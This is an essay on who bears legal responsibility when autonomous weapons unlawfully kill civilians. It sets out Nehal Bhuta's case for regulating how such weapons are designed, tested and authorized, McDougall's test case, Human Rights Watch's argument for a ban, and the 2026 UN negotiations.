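# Nehal Bhuta on Accountability Gaps for Autonomous Weapons under International Law

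## Who can be held responsible for an unlawful attack

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An accountability gap exists when such a weapon causes unlawful harm, for example by unlawfully killing civilians during a war, and the law offers no way to hold any person or body responsible. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and the fear of such a gap has been among the main arguments for banning or restricting them. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch says there is a gap and wants a ban. Other writers deny that the gap exists, or that it matters much.

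The international lawyer Nehal Bhuta has written on the problem for more than a decade, with particular attention to the rules that apply before anyone uses the weapon. He holds the Chair of Public International Law at the University of Edinburgh and, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta*, worked with Human Rights Watch before he entered academia. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), which Bhuta edited with Beck and colleagues, collects essays by roboticists, lawyers, philosophers and sociologists, and followed a 2014 workshop in Florence. Bhuta co-wrote one chapter and the conclusion. He also sat on the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023. The chair and all seventeen commissioners share responsibility for its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025).

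### What counts as an autonomous weapon

There is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The most widely cited one, from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, covers weapons that can select and engage targets after activation without further input from an operator, even if a human supervisor can override them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines them similarly. It adds that the user "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck" (ICRC, 2026), because sensors trigger the strike when something in the environment matches a general target profile. This matters a good deal because criminal responsibility normally depends on what the user knew and intended.

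Definitions of this kind are too broad. Carrie McDougall (2019) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* that they cover both weapons already in service, such as the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, and imagined machines that learn for themselves and operate under no policy limits. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and engineers do not agree on how much of it future weapons will have. Two lawyers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "autonomous weapons" because one is thinking of the Phalanx and the other of a weapon that nobody has built yet. McDougall thinks many participants in the debate misunderstand each other for this reason.

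Almost nobody proposes to hold the machine itself responsible. States meeting under the UN convention on conventional weapons have agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. But they have left largely open how humans would answer for violations in practice, as Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) observe in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

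An attack is unlawful in the sense used here if it breaches international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. This law forbids attacks directed at civilians (the principle of distinction) and attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage (proportionality). It also requires attackers to take precautions to spare civilians. Because the proportionality rule permits some incidental deaths, killing a civilian is not always unlawful, and even an unlawful death is not always a war crime. Bo and colleagues describe war crimes as only the serious violations of humanitarian law, and violations of humanitarian law as only some of the wrongful acts for which states are responsible. A state can therefore break the law through an attack in which no individual commits a crime.

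### Individual criminal responsibility

Individual criminal responsibility is a person's liability to punishment for an international crime. Discussions of autonomous weapons usually take their definitions from the ICC's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the treaty that established the permanent criminal court in The Hague. The most relevant offence is the war crime of attacking civilians, which has five elements:

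1. The accused directed an attack.
2. Its target was a civilian population, or individual civilians who were taking no direct part in the fighting.
3. The accused meant those civilians to be the target.
4. The attack happened during an armed conflict and was linked to it.
5. The accused knew the facts that made the situation an armed conflict.

This crime does not require a death. Even a large number of deaths does not establish it, because the third element concerns what the attacker was aiming at. The related crimes of wilful killing (in wars between states) and murder (in other armed conflicts) do require a death, and the perpetrator must have known the facts that gave the victim protected status.

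Under Article 30 of the Statute, the prosecution must prove intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends conduct if they mean to engage in it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge of a circumstance is awareness that it exists.

The phrase about the ordinary course of events causes most of the difficulty. In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom prosecutors had charged over a massacre in the village of Bogoro in February 2003, the ICC (2014) held that the phrase means "virtual certainty". The accused must have found it "nigh on impossible" to envisage that the consequence would not follow. The judges did not require absolute certainty, because absolute certainty about the future is impossible to prove. They reasoned that because the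 drafters wrote "will occur", a person who foresees only that something may occur does not meet the test.

That reading excludes recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, and the related civil-law concept of *dolus eventualis*. Suppose a commander believes that a weapon has a one-in-ten chance of mistaking a funeral for a column of troops, and launches it anyway. Many national courts would call this reckless. But the commander sees the mourners' deaths as possible, not nearly certain, and so did not intend them under Article 30. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, by contrast, recognised recklessness in their case law. Bo and colleagues note that the unpredictability of autonomous weapons has revived the debate over whether taking such risks should be a war crime.

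The virtual-certainty test applies to consequences, so it fits murder, where the consequence is a death. For the crime of attacking civilians, however, the Katanga judges treated the choice of target as part of the conduct, so the prosecution must show that the accused meant to attack civilians and was aware that they were civilians. McDougall extends the language of virtual certainty to that awareness. On either reading, an operator who sincerely expected the weapon to strike only soldiers has a strong defence. Article 32 of the Statute supports that defence by allowing a mistake of fact to exclude responsibility where it negates the mental element.

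The ICC judges accepted that they could infer an intention to attack civilians from the methods used and the number and status of the victims, and that the use of weapons with indiscriminate effects might be evidence of it. They added that an indiscriminate attack does not automatically amount to an attack on civilians, because the attacker's state of mind is decisive. The offence does not cover an attack aimed at a military objective that incidentally affects civilians.

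### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes that their subordinates commit. It looks promising for autonomous weapons because it demands less in the way of knowledge. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets out the conditions for a military commander:

- Forces under the commander's effective command and control, or effective authority and control, committed a crime.
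- The commander knew of the crime or, in the circumstances at the time, should have known that the forces were committing it or about to do so.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

The crime must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control over those forces. The knowledge standard is higher for civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

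Under command responsibility, a commander can be liable for crimes they "should have known" about, a negligence standard well below virtual certainty. But the doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and the ICC has jurisdiction only over human beings. If the soldier who activated the weapon lacked criminal intent, no subordinate committed a crime that the commander could have prevented. The law would have to change for the weapon to count as the subordinate. Even then, McDougall argues, a commander who had good reason to believe that the weapon would obey the rules might not be liable under the "should have known" standard.

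### State responsibility

The third form of responsibility is that of the state whose forces used the weapon. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the basic rules in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

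Attributing a military attack to a state is usually easy. An army is an organ of its state, and under Article 7 its conduct remains the state's even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, likewise makes each party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. An autonomous weapon is not a member of the armed forces, but the Commission's commentary explains that a state can act only through human beings, so the conduct to attribute is the human decision to field or launch the weapon. Under the Commission's articles, a private manufacturer's conduct counts as the state's in limited circumstances, for example when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

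State responsibility generally does not depend on intent. The International Law Commission's articles cover the consequences of a breach, while other rules, which lawyers call primary rules, define what states owe. Any requirement of intent must therefore come from the primary rule. The ban on genocide has one, since genocide means acts committed with the aim of destroying a group. Where the primary rule has no such requirement, the Commission wrote, "it is only the act of a State that matters".

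McDougall concludes from this that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to pose any special problem for state responsibility. Bo and colleagues are more cautious, with some reason, because states have not settled how the rules apply to unintended harm, including whether an accidental strike on civilians is a breach. A malfunction may not violate the principle of distinction if the principle forbids only the deliberate targeting of civilians, but it may well do so if the principle also obliges states to keep their weapons from striking civilians.

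A state might also plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made compliance materially impossible. Under Article 23 (International Law Commission, 2001), the defence fails if the state helped cause the situation or had assumed the risk of it. A government that deployed a weapon knowing that it could not fully predict the weapon's behaviour would have trouble denying that it had done either.

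A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it and make reparation for the injury, but state responsibility does not carry prison sentences. It applies alongside individual criminal responsibility, and Article 25 of the Rome Statute provides that its rules on individuals do not affect the responsibility of states.

### The test case

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges each state party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before fielding it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself.

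McDougall first sets aside the many possible killings by autonomous weapons in which it is fairly clear who is to blame. An operator who deliberately gives the weapon unlawful targeting instructions is responsible for attacking civilians, much as someone who fires a rifle at them would be. A programmer who secretly designs the weapon to kill civilians commits the crime through the unwitting soldiers who deploy it. If a commander learns that an innocent programming error makes the weapon fire indiscriminately but keeps using the weapon, the commander probably has the necessary intent from that point on. Sending a weapon into a crowded district while knowing that it cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians could support a charge of murder or wilful killing.

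Responsibility is harder to decide when an operator can formally veto any attack, and so seems responsible for each one, but may be unable to make a real decision about the target. The weapon may identify and engage a target faster than anyone can react, and the operator may have no independent information with which to judge the weapon's choice. McDougall argues that without a real decision by the operator, the mental element is missing.

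Her test case removes every such source of blame. A state develops an autonomous weapon that passes its Article 36 review, and testing shows that forces can use it in compliance with humanitarian law. Nobody programs or deploys it for an unlawful purpose. Then, because of machine learning, it behaves in a way nobody predicted and unlawfully kills civilians before any human has a realistic chance to stop it.

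McDougall concedes that this is speculative, and that many experts doubt such a weapon could ever satisfy the rules on distinction, let alone proportionality. But a weapon might behave unpredictably simply because its instructions leave a gap, and no testing programme can try every situation in advance. She cites a neural network that researchers at Stanford and Google trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. It developed techniques for avoiding the task that its instructions had not ruled out.

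When McDougall asks whether anyone could be held to account for these deaths, she uses "accountability" to mean only individual criminal responsibility. Her version of the gap is therefore narrower than one in which no state is responsible either. It is consistent to say that no individual is guilty in the test case and that the state must still pay reparations. Most of those who worry about the gap consider reparations alone too weak a response to the unlawful killing of civilians.

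## Bhuta's view: diffuse responsibility and rules that apply before use

Bhuta is concerned that autonomous weapons can make it hard to work out who is responsible for an unlawful killing. He proposes regulating how states develop, test and authorize these weapons. He has not set this view out in one place. Two co-written chapters from 2016 contain the legal question he starts from, and the Global Commission's 2025 report is a joint work. He gives his opinions in his name alone only in an October 2025 interview in the journal *Nature*, where he said little about legal doctrine.

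### Design, testing and authorization

Much of the early debate concerned a hypothetical machine that could find, track and fire on a target without human help while obeying the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016), in *Autonomy and uncertainty*, call this machine "a fantastic ideal type". They object to defining autonomous weapons this way because the definition assumes what lawyers ought to examine. If the machine obeys the law by definition, the main question left is whether killing by machine offends human dignity, and they expect reasonable people to disagree about that.

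The definition also turns legal questions into technical ones. Suppose a manufacturer says that its weapon recognises surrendering soldiers more reliably than infantry do. A lawyer advising on the weapon can say only that it is probably lawful if the engineers are right. That leaves open who tested the weapon, in what terrain, what error rate counts as a pass, and which official signs the approval. Bhuta and his co-author, Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos, argue that lawyers should first ask whether international law sets any standards or procedures for the design, testing, verification and authorization of such weapons. They considered this question urgent and thought it might expose deeper legal problems.

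Bhuta and Pantazopoulos's argument bears on McDougall's test case, an unlawful killing that nobody intended or foresaw. McDougall assumes that the weapon passed its review, while Bhuta and Pantazopoulos ask what the review should have required. If the law requires little, it is easy to imagine such a killing happening even though everyone acted in good faith. Under stricter requirements, whoever approved the weapon too soon would be at fault for some killings that seem to be nobody's fault.

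Bhuta wrote the same volume's conclusion, *Present futures* (2016), with his fellow editors Susanne Beck and Robin Geiß. Its summary discusses how people argue about technology that does not exist yet, and does not address legal responsibility. The editors point out that predictions influence what people do now, and that a vivid picture of one future can draw attention away from others. This fits the complaint that lawyers are spending time on a perfectly law-abiding machine instead of the imperfect weapons that armies will actually test and buy.

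### Shared responsibility

The Global Commission examined the period before use in much more detail nine years later. Bhuta was one of eight commissioners who led or co-led its workstreams, but he did not sit on the five-member drafting committee. Another workstream leader, Mary Ellen O'Connell, had called for a ban on autonomous weapons in a 2023 article, and Bhuta opposes such a ban. The Commission's report therefore reflects what commissioners with quite different views could accept, and is weak evidence of Bhuta's own view on any particular point.

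GC REAIM divides legal responsibility into a duty to comply with the law in advance and a duty to hold people to account afterwards. Most of its proposals concern the first duty. The "responsibility by design" in its title means building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development, and into the military institutions that use it.

Because many people help make and use a military AI system, the commission treats responsibility as distributed, joint or shared among individuals and groups. It leaves the existing rules on operators, commanders and states in place, and warns against extending command responsibility to a commander's relationship with a machine. In a footnote, it adds that lawyers should examine whether AI changes the relationships between humans enough to require adjustments to the doctrine. The commission also notes that international law imposes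 no direct liability on companies, although developers should ensure that their products do not contribute to violations.

Even on Bhuta's view, no one in the test case would be convicted, because the operator lacks criminal intent and the weapon cannot count as a guilty subordinate.

### From shared to diffuse

A month later, in the *Nature* article *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, Fleming (2025) asked Bhuta who is responsible when autonomous weapons kill. Bhuta replied that when many people share responsibility, accountability might become "so diffuse that it's hard to identify" the people behind a violation. He considers this problem common to complex modern technologies.

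One reason Bhuta gave is that operators may lack training in when to ignore a system's recommendations. Another is that they may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A system may also be systematically biased in how it picks targets, in which case he placed responsibility "somewhere between the developer and the military officials who authorize its use".

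In a hypothetical case, a weapon trained on images in which most men carrying long objects were fighters kills farmers carrying tools. The developer says that the defence ministry supplied the images. The ministry's official relied on good test results, the commander relied on the official's approval, and the operator had a few seconds and no other source of information. Each of them contributed to the deaths, and each can blame someone else. If the developer is a company, responsibility is even harder to assign, because the commission's observation about corporate liability means that the developer's end of Bhuta's "somewhere" lies largely outside international law.

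Read literally, Bhuta's remark is about a lack of evidence: a culprit exists but is hard to identify, and a better investigation might find them. In an accountability gap like the test case, investigators could learn everything that everyone knew and did and still find no crime. Bhuta did not say which problem he meant, distinguish criminal from state responsibility, or mention command responsibility. The interview therefore suggests that he sees a serious threat to accountability, but not that he thinks the law leaves some killings for which nobody could be held responsible.

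### One launch and five thousand

A simple calculation, not Bhuta's own, illustrates why rules on authorization might succeed where a trial of one commander would fail. If a weapon makes one wrongful strike per 1,000 engagements, and each launch leads to one independent engagement, the chance of at least one wrongful strike in *n* launches is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Launches | Expected wrongful strikes | Chance of at least one |
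|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

A commander who launches the weapon once takes a 0.1% risk of killing civilians. That is far below the virtual certainty that the ICC requires, and many people would not even call it reckless. About five in 5,000 such launches would kill a group of civilians, but prosecutors who examined the launches one at a time might find every decision defensible.

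The official who approves the weapon for general use, by contrast, can foresee the five wrongful strikes. That official could demand a lower error rate, keep the weapon away from towns, or require a halt after the first unexplained strike. Lowering the error rate to one in 2,000 engagements would prevent two or three wrongful strikes on average, although no individual commander would notice the difference.

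Testing rules matter for a similar reason. A weapon with this error rate has a 74% chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake, so a ministry could easily approve it in good faith after a perfect test record. It would take about 3,000 flawless trials to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. A law that requires testing without specifying the number of trials leaves that decision to the people who want the weapon.

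Real errors would not be independent, since every copy of the weapon may run the same software. A biased system might work well for months in open country and then make the same mistake throughout a city. The expected number of wrongful strikes could still be five, but they would come in clusters, and trials in the desert would give little warning of them. This strengthens the case for approving a weapon only for the conditions in which it has been tested.

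Courts seem unlikely to treat the approving official's statistical foresight as intent to murder, even though a 99.3% chance of a wrongful strike comes close to virtual certainty on paper. A general who approves a long artillery campaign can also foresee that some shells will go astray and kill civilians, so the same reasoning would make a great many officers murderers. The official's decision is a better subject for regulation than for a murder trial.

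### Due diligence and its limits

The legal basis for such regulation may already exist. GC REAIM points to due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent, stop or redress harm. The commissioners say that the requirements of this duty change with the risks, so states must adopt new technical guidelines and best practices as they emerge. They conclude that states must set up robust procedures for testing and evaluating military AI.

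The commission cites a more detailed study, *'Handle with Care'*, by the international lawyers Coco and Dias (2024). They regard due diligence as a flexible standard of conduct that appears in many obligations, rather than as one free-standing rule. One source of due diligence is the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Coco and Dias find related duties in humanitarian law and human rights law. For AI, they propose impact assessments, testing and training, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation.

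They also argue that a state may be liable for failing to prevent, halt or redress harm from AI, whether or not any individual is accountable. This could help a claimant because it is unsettled whether an accidental strike on civilians breaches the principle of distinction. A government that skipped obvious tests might have breached a duty of care either way, and the claimant would then have to prove only that the government was careless.

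Enforcement is the weak point. Each state carries out its own Article 36 reviews, often in secret. GC REAIM recommends national policies with compliance monitoring, a permanent international dialogue and a network of experts, none of which could punish a government. Of its five core recommendations, only the one on human control of nuclear weapons calls for a legally binding commitment. The due diligence cases that Coco and Dias rely on, such as *Corfu Channel* and a later dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, were between states. The families of civilians killed would normally need their own government to bring the claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

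Due diligence may also produce little accountability in the hardest cases. A state that tests thoroughly, trains its operators and monitors the weapon has met the standard, even if the weapon then does something nobody foresaw, as in the test case. Bhuta's remedy would make such cases rarer and reclassify some of them as negligence by the state, but the rest would still have no guilty individual.

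Regulation could do more where the problem is finding the culprit. GC REAIM notes that armed forces already maintain traceable chains of responsibility for older weapons. If the law required a named official to approve each weapon and record its known error rates, investigators could establish who knew what. An officer who kept using a weapon after reading a damning test report would find it much harder to plead a mistake of fact. But the same records would protect officials who followed every step of an inadequate procedure, so the value of such a rule depends heavily on how demanding the procedure is.

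### Why Bhuta opposes a ban

Bhuta told Fleming that a ban "might seem attractive" but would be ineffective, because international law depends on the consent of states and some might refuse. Even if all agreed, changes in the technology might quickly make the ban useless. He would prefer states to converge on regulatory structures that they regard as effective ways of complying with the law they already accept.

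The point about consent counts against binding regulation almost as much as against a ban. A government that wants few limits on autonomous weapons has reason to reject demanding testing rules too. Bhuta could answer that states will accept regulation more easily because it lets them keep the weapons, and that a state may adopt good testing rules anyway to protect its own troops from malfunctioning weapons. His argument about changing technology is stronger. A ban has to define what it forbids, and engineers can design around the definition, whereas the requirements of due diligence change with the risks.

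States can combine prohibitions with regulations, as the draft that governments discussed at the UN in 2026 did. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes this structure as a valuable framework.

### The UN talks in 2026

Bhuta was fairly hopeful that states would agree on an international framework. He told Fleming that the current US administration rejects unnecessary constraints on advanced weapons, but that most other countries still want some form of global governance. He named the United Kingdom, Australia, France, Germany and, "at least in official public statements", China as examples of a more careful approach. He feared that the lack of a framework would lead to an arms race in which states leave out safeguards to avoid falling behind.

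His caution about China was justified. In February 2026, China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on responsible military AI in Spain, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI. The summit was the third in the series that led to the Global Commission.

The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons went better for a while. A March draft repeated that responsibility cannot pass to machines and referred to a chain of human command and control, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), a submission by a coalition campaigning for a treaty. On 4 September the convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*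 that the agreed elements include human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and measures on responsibility and accountability. These elements are close to the kind of regulation Bhuta recommends.

The group had agreed on the elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. At the same meeting, Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. China supported developing rules further within the convention.

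On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) took the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls. The convention's review conference opened in Geneva just over two weeks later. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to work on a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding.

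The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a deal was therefore likely to be limited to modest terms that every party could accept. Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. That could produce binding rules sooner, but they would not bind the United States or Russia if those countries stayed out.

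## Human Rights Watch's case for a gap and a ban

Human Rights Watch wants binding rules that include a ban, and the accountability gap is one of its reasons. *Mind the Gap* (2015), which it published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gives the detailed argument. The report covers "fully autonomous weapons", which select and attack targets without meaningful human control, a narrower category than autonomous weapons as usually defined. This includes weapons whose supervisors have no real chance to intervene, but not those whose operators can effectively review and veto each strike. The report treats the Phalanx gun only as a precursor.

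### Why a person should answer

The argument depends on the claim that an individual or a company, and not only a state, should answer for an unlawful killing. Human Rights Watch expects punishment to deter, because people consider the likely consequences of an offence before committing it. Punishment also shows victims that someone wronged them and that their rights matter. Identifying the guilty protects everyone else from collective blame, which can lead to revenge after a war. The former war crimes judge Antonio Cassese thought that trials had done this for Germans who were not responsible for the Holocaust.

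Human Rights Watch adds that international law requires accountability. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, requires states to give an effective remedy to anyone whose rights they violate. The UN committee that interprets the treaty says this duty includes investigating allegations and, for some violations, bringing the perpetrators to justice. The Geneva Conventions also require states to prosecute the most serious war crimes.

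The duty to prosecute war crimes gives Human Rights Watch's argument little support. It applies only if someone has committed a war crime, and the difficulty with autonomous weapons is that perhaps nobody has. McDougall calls this part of the reasoning circular. The right to a remedy supports the argument better because it also covers investigation and reparation, which victims can claim even when nobody can be convicted.

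### No guilty machine, operator or commander

An autonomous weapon could do something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, such as firing on a surrendering soldier. But the weapon has no intentions, international courts try only human beings, and a machine cannot experience punishment. Human Rights Watch considers this situation new because, until now, a person selected the target, and a court could at least in principle punish that person.

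The operator is responsible for deploying the weapon, but is guilty of a crime only if they deployed it to commit one. The same is true of programmers and manufacturers, who may know even less about the circumstances in which the weapon will fight. Even if someone had criminal intent, prosecutors might struggle to prove who it was, because the operator and the programmers all give the weapon something like orders and each can blame the others.

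That leaves command responsibility, which Human Rights Watch argues fails for four reasons. The first, that there is no guilty subordinate, is enough to defeat the case under current law. The other three matter only if courts or governments decide to treat the weapon as a subordinate anyway.

The commander must also have known, or had reason to know, about the crime. A commander who knew each target in advance and could veto it would not be using a fully autonomous weapon. Prosecutors would therefore have to show that earlier events had put the commander on notice. Human Rights Watch asks whether one weapon's mistake would put the commander on notice about every weapon with the same software, and whether a weapon that mistook a civilian for a fighter would give the commander reason to know that it might also misjudge proportionality.

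This objection is weaker than the first. Human Rights Watch relies on rulings of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which required commanders to have received alarming information. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard appears easier for prosecutors to meet. The objection also weakens with time, because after one well-documented wrongful strike, a commander who kept launching identical copies of the weapon could hardly claim to be surprised by the next. Human Rights Watch is most worried about the period before anyone is on notice. In that period, a weapon could attack civilians repeatedly without anyone being liable, whereas soldiers who did the same would themselves be liable.

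The third obstacle is that the commander must have failed to prevent or punish the crime. Nobody can punish a machine, and prevention may be impossible if the weapon acts too fast or loses contact with its base. The commander could prevent every crime by never launching the weapon, but Human Rights Watch points out that holding it back when no crime was foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it. The last requirement, effective control over the subordinate, largely repeats this one, since the tribunals define control as the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes.

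### Lawsuits, compensation and the state

Civil courts can order compensation without proof of criminal intent. Human Rights Watch focuses on the United States because US courts have a reputation for favouring plaintiffs and US companies lead in autonomous technology. It reasons that victims who could not win there would be unlikely to win elsewhere.

The US government is immune from lawsuits unless it agrees to them. It has agreed by law to many kinds of claims, but with exceptions for policy decisions, combat and events in foreign countries, and most strikes by autonomous weapons would fall under at least one of these exceptions. After the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American courts rejected the claims of the passengers' heirs against the government, and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon was also immune. Contractors also have a defence if the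 government approved precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor did not conceal a known danger.

Even without these immunities, the victims would have to prove that the weapon was defective. If a car's brakes fail, a court can infer a defect, because brakes that work as designed do not fail. But a weapon that kills civilians may be working as designed, since humanitarian law permits some incidental deaths. The victims could argue instead that the design was unreasonably dangerous. Courts often assess such claims by asking whether a safer alternative existed, and for a new kind of weapon there might be nothing to compare it with.

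A government could avoid these problems by compensating victims on proof of harm alone, as the United States does for some vaccine injuries. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to this, and argues that such payments would not deter enough or assign blame. The objection about blame is stronger, because having to pay for every wrongful death would give a defence ministry some reason to prevent them, but the families would still have no finding that anyone had done wrong.

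*Mind the Gap* discusses state responsibility only briefly. It accepts that responsibility "could be assigned relatively easily to the user state" and that this might change the state's behaviour, then turns to individuals and companies. The gap in its title is therefore a gap in personal accountability, which would remain even if the state were held responsible.

Human Rights Watch could reply that a state's responsibility does little for a family that cannot sue. This is a serious problem, but it is one of enforcement, because immunity keeps a case out of court without making the attack lawful. The same immunity protects governments whose pilots or gunners kill civilians, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not remove it.

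### Proposals to change criminal law

States could address a gap in criminal responsibility by changing the law so that someone can be found guilty, and McDougall reviews several proposals. Peter Margulies would extend command responsibility to the supervision of machines and require "dynamic diligence" from commanders. Commanders would need technical expertise, real-time monitoring, frequent reviews of the weapon's performance, and adjustable limits on how long and how far it operates and how much collateral damage it may risk. People would also have to be able to interpret the weapon's choice of targets.

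These duties would make it easier to convict a careless commander. But the commander in McDougall's test case, where a reviewed and tested weapon unpredictably kills civilians, might have fulfilled them all. McDougall observes that nearly all the case law on command responsibility requires a real dereliction of duty. She adds that a commander who was derelict in this way could probably be prosecuted as a perpetrator anyway, without treating the weapon as a subordinate.

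Geoffrey Corn and Neha Jain would assign responsibility for earlier decisions. Corn would hold the officials who procure and field the weapon accountable for "objectively foreseeable failures" of its review and validation. Jain would hold the commander who authorizes it for a particular operation liable if that commander should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but missed it through gross carelessness. Both hope the threat of prosecution would encourage care even if trials were rare.

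Jain's chapter appeared in the volume Bhuta co-edited, but the proposal is hers alone. It targets some of the people Bhuta does, namely those who authorize the weapon's use. An official who approved a weapon after a few hundred desert trials and then sent it into a city might well be guilty under Jain's or Corn's rule. In the test case, however, the officials made every proper assessment, so they would be acquitted too.

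Hin-Yan Liu, another contributor to the volume, would make it a crime to introduce such weapons onto the battlefield. He compares them to child soldiers. International criminal law punishes the adults who recruit children, whatever the children then do, and Liu would likewise punish whoever brings into a war an entity that cannot be responsible. This covers the test case, because the crime is complete before the weapon kills anyone. But McDougall points out that it amounts to a ban. She also doubts Liu's claim that it would avoid the difficulty of negotiating a treaty, since states would have to agree on the new crime.

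The most recent proposal would rely on judges instead of new treaties. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) discuss software that recommends targets to people, not fully autonomous weapons. Their main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected militants in Gaza. Its error rate was reportedly about 10%, and analysts often spent twenty seconds on each target, mostly checking that the person was male.

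Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat such systems as "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators". Treating them as subordinates would make commanders, developers and procurement officers liable for failing to supervise them. Treating them as co-perpetrators would make people who knowingly contributed to their unlawful attacks liable as accessories, an approach modelled on the ICC's conviction of Germain Katanga for helping the fighters who attacked Bogoro. They reject strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of fault.

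The comparison with Katanga is flawed because the fighters he helped had formed a common purpose to commit crimes, whereas a machine has no purpose of its own. McDougall similarly objects to prosecuting programmers as accessories, because an accessory is liable only if somebody else commits the crime. Scharf and Bazzy also suggest that knowingly running a serious risk could be enough for liability, although the Katanga judgment required virtual certainty about consequences. Their approach is most persuasive for a system like Lavender, where the people in charge knew about the errors and kept the checks superficial. It is weaker in the test case, where nobody knew of any such problem.

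No proposal that requires fault covers the test case, and redrafting will not change this, because the test case assumes that nobody was at fault. Only strict liability, as in Liu's proposal, would produce a conviction, and the person convicted might have taken every reasonable precaution.

### From the gap to a ban

Bhuta and Human Rights Watch both describe responsibility as spread among many people, though Bhuta does not make this comparison himself. They disagree about the consequences. Human Rights Watch recognises the difficulty Bhuta describes in finding the culprit, but its main argument would hold even if investigators knew all the facts, so better records would do little to answer it.

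Human Rights Watch prefers a ban to regulation mainly because it expects even generally responsible armies to use autonomous weapons widely in populated areas once they have them. Such armies used cluster munitions that way, although defenders of those weapons had argued that forces could lawfully fire them at an isolated target in the desert. Human Rights Watch also fears that repressive governments and armed groups would acquire autonomous weapons and remove any built-in limits. A ban would also be simpler to enforce, since inspectors would not have to decide whether each use had complied with the rules.

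Bhuta doubts that a ban would work, because some states would refuse to join and the technology would change. Human Rights Watch responds to the first point that the stigma of a ban can influence even states that stay outside the treaty. Neither side can prove its prediction, but recent events give some reason to distrust rules that a government sets for itself. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a US Defense Department memo in January apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a good argument for binding rules, though not specifically for a ban.

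The accountability gap alone does not justify a ban. Suppose soldiers would unlawfully kill ten civilians in an operation and courts would convict two of the soldiers, while autonomous weapons would unlawfully kill four civilians and courts would convict nobody. Someone who values accountability mainly as a deterrent should prefer the weapons, because deterrence is meant to prevent deaths. Someone who cares about retribution might still object that four families would never see anyone punished. To justify a ban on the basis of the gap, Human Rights Watch needs to show either that the weapons would not save lives or that punishing the guilty matters more than the lives saved.

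It mostly takes the first course. *Mind the Gap* calls it "unprovable and unlikely" that machines would outperform people at the judgments that humanitarian law requires. If this claim about the weapons' performance is right, there is a strong case against them even if courts could always find someone to punish. Human Rights Watch says that the accountability problem adds to the moral, legal and technological case for a ban, which is a weaker claim than that the gap alone justifies one.

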